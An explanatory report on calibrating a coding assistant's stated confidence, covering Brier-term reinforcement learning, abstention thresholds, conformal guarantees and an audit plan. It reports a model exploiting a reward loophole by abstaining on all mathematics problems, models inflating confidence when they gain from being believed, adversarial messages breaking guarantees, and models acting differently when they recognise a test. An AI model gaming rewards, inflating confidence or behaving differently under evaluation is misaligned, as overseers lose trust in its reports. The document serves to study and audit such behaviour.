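They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs, and removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. The model reasoned, answered, wrote an analysis of its uncertainty, and then stated a confidence. The right-hand columns show averages across six other sets of questions.

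| Signal and training reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Stated confidence, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Token probability, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Separate classifier, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
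| Stated confidence, Brier term added | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After training on correctness alone, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance, so a recalibration map could have done little to improve it. Adding the Brier term raised the AUROC to 0.69 and lowered accuracy by about one point. But on the original questions, the ordinary model's token probabilities ranked answers slightly better, and a recalibration map could probably have removed most of their calibration error. The Brier term had a clearer advantage on the other question sets, where the new stated confidence ranked answers best. That confidence still had an ECE of 0.21 there, which is too high for our team to rely on without a map.

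Most of the improvement came from the reward. When the researchers told the Brier-trained model to skip its analysis of uncertainty, ECE on the original questions rose only to 0.09. When they asked the ordinary model to write such an analysis, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

### How much weight the score can have

With a weight *k* on the Brier term, an honest report scores *p* − *kp*(1 − *p*) on average, where *p* is the probability that the answer is correct. With *k* = 2 this is *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative when *p* is between 0 and a half. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 scores 0, so a model does better by giving up on hard questions than by trying. The weight has to be 1 or less to avoid this.

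Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested the prediction on Qwen2.5 3B in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. The table shows the model's accuracy on a similar set of questions with missing paragraphs and on the easier problems from a mathematics set.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
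| Brier term only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness plus Brier term, weight 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness plus Brier term, weight 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |

With a weight of 2, the model stopped trying to answer some questions and all of the mathematics problems, in some cases answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The same reward did almost no harm on a second mathematics set, so training doesn't always lead the model to exploit the loophole.

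The safe rewards can be interpreted as averages of tests with different confidence thresholds. Kalai and colleagues propose tests with a stated confidence threshold *t* and a penalty for errors that makes answering worthwhile only when confidence exceeds *t*. Tan and colleagues show that averaging such tests over many thresholds always gives a safe reward. The reward with a Brier weight of 1 is one of these averages, with more weight on low thresholds.

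Some plausible penalties aren't proper scores. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests penalising the absolute difference between confidence and outcome. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, honestly reporting 0.7 brings an average penalty of 0.42, while reporting 1 brings only 0.30, so this method would encourage the overconfidence it is meant to prevent.

A model can't use this loophole when it can't choose to be wrong. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), models predicted events they couldn't influence, and training on any of several proper scores lowered both the Brier score and ECE on 965 new questions. *ConfTuner* (2025) uses the Brier score as a supervised loss on the words that state the confidence, without reinforcement learning.

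### Later attempts

Ma, Wen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with Damani's reward and found a larger drop in accuracy. The model scored 32.8% on one competition mathematics test, compared with 40.0% after training on correctness alone, and 26.7% on a set of programming problems, compared with 32.0%. Its average accuracy over five mathematics sets was only about one point lower, however, because it did better on some of the easier ones.

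They argue that when a model is overconfident, a training step that raises accuracy tends to worsen calibration, and one that improves calibration tends to lower accuracy. This doesn't contradict Damani and colleagues' proof, which describes the best possible end point, not the path to it. They therefore apply the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer, and the confidence reward only to the words stating the confidence. This raised accuracy to 41.6% on the competition test and 31.4% on the programming problems, with slightly lower ECE than Damani's reward on both. Their confidence reward also uses the absolute difference, but it compares confidence partly with the average success of eight responses, so it pushes confidence less strongly towards 0 and 1.

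Sometimes a Brier term has no visible effect. Xi and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with a similar reward for 437 steps, and its average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while its accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. They did little tuning, so the method may still work for that model, but a supplier's statement that it trained a model for calibration isn't evidence that the training worked.

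### Whether the calibration survives another reward

None of these studies trains a model with a Brier term and then continues with a different reward, so nobody has directly measured how long the calibration lasts. Theory gives little reason to expect it to last. A correctness-only reward is the same whatever confidence the model states, so it does nothing to preserve accurate reports. Among the rewards Tan and colleagues compared for over- and underconfidence, correctness-only training generally left models the most overconfident. A later reward for being believed would be worse, because it would encourage inflated confidence with no scoring term to penalize it.

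The indirect evidence is mixed. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning generally made stated confidence less accurate, and in one case worsened the Brier score by 14.7 points. In the more encouraging *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a judge model rated the answers of Qwen3-1.7B during 100 steps of training, and its average rating stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy even as the answers changed. But this tests whether a judge stays calibrated on new answers, not whether it stays calibrated when it is itself trained towards a new reward.

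A developer who wants the calibration to last should therefore keep the Brier term in every later stage of reinforcement learning. Our team can ask the supplier whether it did so, but the answer doesn't replace the check on 200 known bugs after each update.

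## Setting thresholds for action and auditing them in use

The team has used a threshold of 0.8 from the start, but the right threshold depends on how much harm a broken fix does compared with the effort of a review. The team also has to keep checking the threshold, because an update, a hostile contributor or a new payment scheme can change the assistant's confidence at any time.

### Risk, coverage and Chow's rule

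Selective prediction means answering only when confidence passes a threshold, and otherwise abstaining or handing the case to someone else. Coverage is the share of cases the system answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. For a threshold *t*,

$$\text{coverage}(t)=\Pr(S\ge t),\qquad \text{risk}(t)=\Pr(Y=0\mid S\ge t)$$

For our team, coverage is the share of fixes that skip review, and risk is the share of those fixes that are broken. Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually raises risk. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every possible threshold. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the modern study of this trade-off to El-Yaniv and Wiener in 2010, and the rule for choosing a point on the curve to Chow in 1970.

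Chow's rule compares two costs. Suppose an error costs 1 and abstaining costs *c*. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, giving it costs 1 − *p* on average, so the system should answer when

$$1-p\le c,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad p\ge 1-c$$

A threshold of 0.8 therefore implies that *c* is 0.2, meaning one broken fix is as bad as five reviews. If a broken fix is as bad as fifty reviews, the threshold should be 0.98.

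This assumes that reviewers catch every broken fix. If they miss a share *m*, the expected loss from sending a fix to review is *c* + *m*(1 − *p*), and the threshold falls to 1 − *c*/(1 − *m*). For example, if reviewers miss a quarter of broken fixes, the threshold falls from 0.8 to about 0.73.

### How a map moves the operating point

Chow's rule needs a calibrated probability, which a recalibration map should provide. A strictly increasing map keeps the answers in the same order, so it leaves the risk-coverage curve unchanged, but it changes which point on the curve a threshold of 0.8 selects. The table uses invented numbers for 100 fixes. For each row, the last two columns give the coverage and risk if the team accepts the fixes in that row and every row above it.

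| Raw confidence | Corrected confidence | Fixes | Worked | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 40 | 36 | 40% | 10% |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 30 | 21 | 70% | 19% |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 20 | 10 | 90% | 26% |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 10 | 3 | 100% | 30% |

The 0.8 threshold accepts 90 fixes when applied to raw confidence, and 23 of them are broken. With *c* = 0.2, the total cost is 23 + 10 × 0.2 = 25. When applied to corrected confidence, the threshold accepts 40 fixes, 4 of them broken, and the cost falls to 4 + 60 × 0.2 = 16. The team could have got the same result without a map by raising the raw threshold to 0.95, but it would have needed the same labels to choose that value.

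A recalibration map fitted on the wrong tasks can change how many answers are accepted and make decisions worse. In their audit of language-model judges, Afrin and Shihab accepted an answer if the judge's confidence was at least 0.5, and set the penalty for abstaining at 0.5. For each domain, they fitted a Platt map on pooled data from the other seven. The maps cut average coverage, the share of answers accepted, from 0.74 to 0.37 and raised the average penalty per decision from 0.507 to 0.728.

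The size of that increase is hard to interpret. Abstentions account for 0.63 × 0.5 = 0.315 of the final cost, which leaves 0.413 for errors among the remaining 37% of answers. Even if all of those answers were wrong, each error must have cost more than 1, and Chow's rule would then call for a threshold above 0.5. Coverage fell because the map pushed many scores below the threshold.

Pooling the other domains probably contributed, because a Platt map carries over their average success rate. If that rate is 45%, a judge that reports 0.9 for every answer accepts nothing after correction, even in a domain where 80% of answers are right. In a hard domain, the corrected confidence is too high instead, because leaving that domain out of the fitting data raises the average success rate. Before our team switches on a map, it should use labelled fixes from the task at hand to compare the loss from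 its decisions with and without the map.

### Selective prediction on unfamiliar questions

*Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) is an early study of this problem in language processing. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model from before the chatbot era, to find answers in passages of text. They then tested it on questions drawn half from the same source as its training data and half from another source. When they ranked answers by the model's own probability, it could answer 48.2% of the questions while keeping 80% accuracy. A perfect ranking would have allowed 74.9%.

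They then trained a separate classifier to predict whether each answer was right from the lengths of the passage and answer and the model's five highest probabilities. This raised coverage to 53.7%, or 56.1% if the classifier's training data included questions from a third source. The model was especially overconfident on unfamiliar questions, so answers with the same top probability had different chances of being right. A function of the top probability alone can't separate those answers, so it couldn't have produced this gain.

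How well a confidence score works also depends on the task. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) had models verify their own answers and used the result as a confidence score. On school science questions, Qwen-7B's error rate at 80% coverage was 27.1% with this score, compared with 36.9% when confidence was the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. On questions about common misconceptions, self-verification reduced the error rate less, from 44.4% to 39.5%, and summing the log-probabilities gave a lower rate of 37.5%.

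Thresholds sometimes carry over to new data. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026), thresholds chosen on one set of long factual texts gave error rates broadly in line with their targets on another set. The two sets pose similar tasks, so this is weaker evidence that thresholds would carry over for a team moving from web applications to embedded software.

### Conformal abstention and its guarantee

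Conformal abstention chooses the threshold so that the error rate among accepted answers stays below a limit with high probability. Suppose the team wants at most 10% of unreviewed fixes to be broken, and accepts a 5% chance (δ) that the method fails. For each candidate threshold, it counts the *n* labelled fixes above the threshold and the *k* of them that failed. It then calculates an upper limit on the true error rate:

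$$U(k,n)=\text{the }(1-\delta)\text{ quantile of }\mathrm{Beta}(k+1,\;n-k)$$

The team uses the lowest threshold for which *U* is at most 10%, and reviews everything if no threshold qualifies. When no fix has failed, *U* = 1 − δ^(1/*n*), so the team needs at least 29 labelled fixes above the threshold.

Trying more thresholds makes it more likely that one will look safe by chance. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by dividing δ by the number of thresholds. With its 101 thresholds, the minimum number of fixes rises from 29 to 73. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) tested the method without that correction as a baseline. Qwen3-4B exceeded the 10% limit in 11% of trials instead of the intended 5%, even though the questions hadn't changed. The missing correction may have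 contributed, as may chance variation in the test sets.

The team should also check which error rate a guarantee limits. According to *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026), an earlier method limits the probability that a model both answers and is wrong. If that limit is 10% and the model answers 20% of questions, half of its answers could be wrong. The team therefore needs a limit on the error rate among the fixes it accepts.

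All these guarantees require the labelled cases and the new ones to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together wouldn't change their joint distribution. A recalibration map requires less, only that the success rate at each confidence stays the same. Suppose half the accepted fixes have 0.95 confidence and 5% of those are broken, while the other half have 0.85 confidence and 15% of those are broken. The overall risk is then 10%. If three quarters of accepted fixes later have 0.85 confidence, the risk rises to 12.5%. The map is still correct and Chow's rule still makes the best decision on every fix, but the 10% guarantee no longer holds.

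Salem and colleagues measured this effect on school science questions. They chose a threshold on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then made half of the test questions hard. Qwen3-4B exceeded the 10% limit in 47% of trials, and Llama 3.1 8B in 32%. With a separate threshold for each difficulty level, neither model exceeded the limit in any trial. They defined difficulty by the model's own confidence, which could have exaggerated the problem. When they used another model's confidence, a single threshold still failed in 31% to 39% of trials.

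Changing the prompt can make a threshold less reliable than changing the mix of questions does. When Salem and colleagues asked Qwen to reason step by step, the old threshold gave an error rate of 20.3%, twice the limit. A threshold fitted under the new prompt lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but it also reduced the share of questions Qwen answered from 67% to 36%. Moving to a new set of questions also required new labels. Twenty-five labelled answers from the new set were too few to certify any threshold for Llama. With 50, Llama could answer 28% of the questions, and with 500 it could answer 70%.

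*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) also chooses thresholds on held-out data, but explicitly claims no conformal guarantee after a shift.

### Why hostile and strategic inputs break the guarantee

An attacker acts after the team has set its threshold and deliberately makes new cases differ from the ones used to set it. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, studied models that see other agents' answers before giving their own. Their conformal method forms a set of every answer option whose probability passes a threshold, which is chosen so that the set contains the right option 90% of the time. When fabricated messages from other agents all supported the same wrong option, the set contained the right option only 74% of the time.

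The rate fell more sharply than average, from 87% to 47%, on questions where the models' combined confidence had been just high enough to keep the right option. An attacker could find such weak points without knowing the right answers, by targeting only the 10% of questions with the lowest reported confidence. That could reduce the rate on those questions from 92% to 52% while the overall rate fell only from 90% to 86%, a change that someone monitoring the average would probably dismiss.

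Hu and Su also tested a safety rule under which the system acts alone only when one option is left in the set, and otherwise asks a person. When the pressure had changed a right answer to a wrong one, the combined system acted on a wrong answer in 12% of cases, and Qwen2.5 32B, the largest model they tested, did so in 71%.

Importance weighting can't repair this, because the questions are the same as before, so every weight is 1. Treating the messages as part of the input doesn't help either, because the attacker can keep changing them, so there is no fixed distribution to estimate. Choosing a new threshold using answers given under pressure restored the 90% rate, but only by making the system refer almost every question to a person. It acted alone on 3.6% of questions, down from 44.6% under normal conditions.

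Exchangeability can't be assumed when a model gains from being believed, even if there is no attacker. In the mathematics test by Arghal and colleagues, a confidence cutoff of 0.90 would have kept errors within a 15% limit when the researchers asked the model directly, but in the game, 26% of the answers above that cutoff were wrong.

Some methods keep adjusting the system after deployment. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) uses a batch of labelled cases after each shift, and *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) tests methods on a stream of questions that switches between two sources. Such methods need feedback on past answers, so a sudden attack can do harm before they have adjusted the threshold.

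### Letting the model decide when to abstain

The team could also describe the payoffs in the prompt and let the model decide when to abstain, instead of applying a threshold to its confidence. Zong and colleagues tried this with GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about obscure subjects. They offered the model 1 point for a right answer, minus 1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". They also asked it to state its confidence and listed five principles about truthfulness and responsibility in the prompt. If *p* is the probability that the model's answer is right, answering scores at least as well on average as abstaining when *p* − (1 − *p*) ≥ 0.4, or *p* ≥ 0.7.

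| Prompt | Coverage | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs, confidence and principles | 56% | 36% |
| Without payoffs | 76% | 43% |
| Without principles | 68% | 42% |
| Without confidence | 25% | 26% |

The payoffs clearly made the model more cautious, but it didn't follow the 0.7 threshold exactly. If it had known its chance of being right on each question and applied the threshold, at most 30% of its answers would have been wrong. Raising the stated penalty for an error from 1 to 100 barely changed its error rate, much as Wang and colleagues found with other models.

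A low error rate can also come from abstaining too much. To check for this, Zong and colleagues asked the model for its best guess whenever it abstained. With the full prompt, it abstained on 64% of the questions it would have got wrong, but also on 19% of those it would have got right.

Applying a threshold to the model's stated confidence worked about as well as using the full prompt, which lets the model decide when to answer. At the same coverage, GPT-5 mini's error rate was 32% with the threshold and 36% with the full prompt. Llama 3 8B did better with the full prompt, with an error rate of 52% compared with 57% for the threshold. Our team would do better to keep the threshold outside the model, so that we can change it without changing the prompt.

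The payoffs in the prompt also changed which outside threshold was safe. For a 20% error limit, the certified threshold on stated confidence was 0.92 when the prompt gave no points for abstaining, 0.88 when it gave 0.4 points, and 0.94 when it added the principles. Of the new questions, 20%, 25% and 16% were above these thresholds. The model and the questions were the same, so the team has to set its threshold under the exact prompt it will use. For a 10% limit, no threshold could be certified under any of the three prompts.

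### An audit plan

The team should begin with a random sample of finished fixes and have the assistant rate its confidence in each one in separate conversations, once with a neutral prompt and once with the earlier sentence about the supplier's fees added. Because the fix is the same, a consistent difference in confidence must come from the prompt. Asking the neutral question twice shows how much the ratings vary by chance.

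The assistant should then write new fixes under both prompts, because an incentive can change the work as well as the rating. Arghal and colleagues compared their two conditions this way, and their results show how grading can mislead. When asked directly, the model nearly always answered with an option's letter. Inside the game, 16.6% of its answers gave something else, usually the option's value, and a program that checked only for letters would have marked these wrong. Accuracy still fell by 4.2 percentage points on the questions where both answers were plain letters, so grading didn't cause the whole drop.

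Once the threshold is in use, the team should thoroughly test a random sample of live fixes, such as one in twenty, regardless of their confidence. If reviewers choose the fixes themselves, they will probably look at the doubtful ones and rarely check those marked 0.95, where inflated confidence does the most harm. The assistant and its supplier shouldn't be able to predict which fixes the team will test.

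The sample has to include fixes that the threshold rejected. Suppose 600 of 1,000 fixes pass the threshold and 90% of them work. The team still wouldn't know whether 30% or 85% of the other 400 would have worked, and at 85% the threshold is wasting reviewers' time. A map refitted on accepted fixes alone would have no data below the threshold. Leaving out rejected fixes would also repeat the bias from the Confidence Game, where an agent turned down after a low report adds no failure to its record. The team should therefore run its hidden tests on the original fix before a reviewer edits it.

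The labels need checking too. When Salem and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels at random, the share of questions Qwen could answer fell from 85% to 8.5%, because the flipped labels made many confident right answers look like errors. Random mistakes like these make the threshold too strict. Tests that miss real bugs make it too lenient, because broken fixes count as successes.

The team can use these labels to draw a risk-coverage curve for each of its confidence signals under both prompts. The best signal may not be the one the team expects. In Salem and colleagues' study, a threshold on token probability let Qwen answer 85% of the questions within the error limit, while a threshold on a linear probe let it answer only 5%.

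Finally, the team should decide in advance when to suspend the threshold and send every fix to a reviewer, because once the threshold saves people work, they have a reason to explain away a bad result. The team should suspend it whenever there is a new model version, system prompt or payment arrangement, until it has fresh labels. It should also suspend the threshold if the success rate falls too low, but to set that limit, the team has to know how many fixes to check.

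### How many answers to label

The figures from Arghal and colleagues offer a realistic target. Suppose the team wants to detect a fall in accuracy from 86.8% to 74.0% among answers with high stated confidence. It uses the usual 5% significance level and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The number of labelled answers in each condition is approximately

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}=\frac{7.84\times(0.115+0.192)}{0.128^2}\approx147$$

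A slightly more careful formula gives 150 answers, all of which must be high-confidence. High-confidence answers made up 69% of the answers given directly and 73% of those given inside the game, so the team would need to draw about 220 answers at random in each condition.

Smaller changes require many more labels. Detecting a fall from 86.8% to 80% takes about 470 high-confidence answers in each condition. The formula also assumes that the answers are independent, but ten fixes to the same bug provide less information than fixes to ten different bugs. If the assistant rates the same fixes under both prompts, each fix needs testing only once, but the analysis then has to account for the overlap between the two groups.

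The same numbers can define the rule for suspension. Suppose fixes above the threshold worked 86.8% of the time when the team set it. The team tests a random sample of 150 new ones and suspends the threshold if fewer than 120 worked. If the true rate is still 86.8%, the chance of a false alarm is about 0.7%. If the true rate has fallen to 74%, the rule detects the drop about 94% of the time. With a fresh sample every month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 8%.

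### Tests the model can recognise

An audit misleads if the assistant behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested. Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b the same tasks in either exam-like or everyday wording. On mathematics, the exam-like wording lengthened the model's reasoning by about 300 to 360 characters. Accuracy rose by 2 percentage points at the medium reasoning setting and 12 at the high setting, with 50 runs in each group. On code repairs at the high setting, the model followed the required output format more often, but its patches were no more likely to pass checks of their content.

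The study also varied what the prompt praised. The model made eight confident errors when the prompt praised competence and four when it praised caution. Each group had only 24 runs, so chance could easily explain that difference. The exam-like wording also asked for visible reasoning, so the model may have been following instructions. The study is therefore better evidence that wording changes a model's behaviour than that the model detected the test.

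The risk still matters for this plan because an assistant could easily recognise a sentence about the supplier's fees as a test. It might report its confidence honestly in the test and inflate it in ordinary work, or do the reverse. Ahmed and colleagues recommend using neutral wording, or running every task under both kinds of wording and reporting the difference. The team should also present its 200 known bugs in the same format as real work and replace some of them regularly.

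Random checks on live fixes are the best protection, because the assistant sees only an ordinary task and the team chooses which fixes to test after the assistant has reported its confidence. If high-confidence fixes work clearly less often in live checks than on the known bugs, the team should suspend the threshold and base the next one on the live results.
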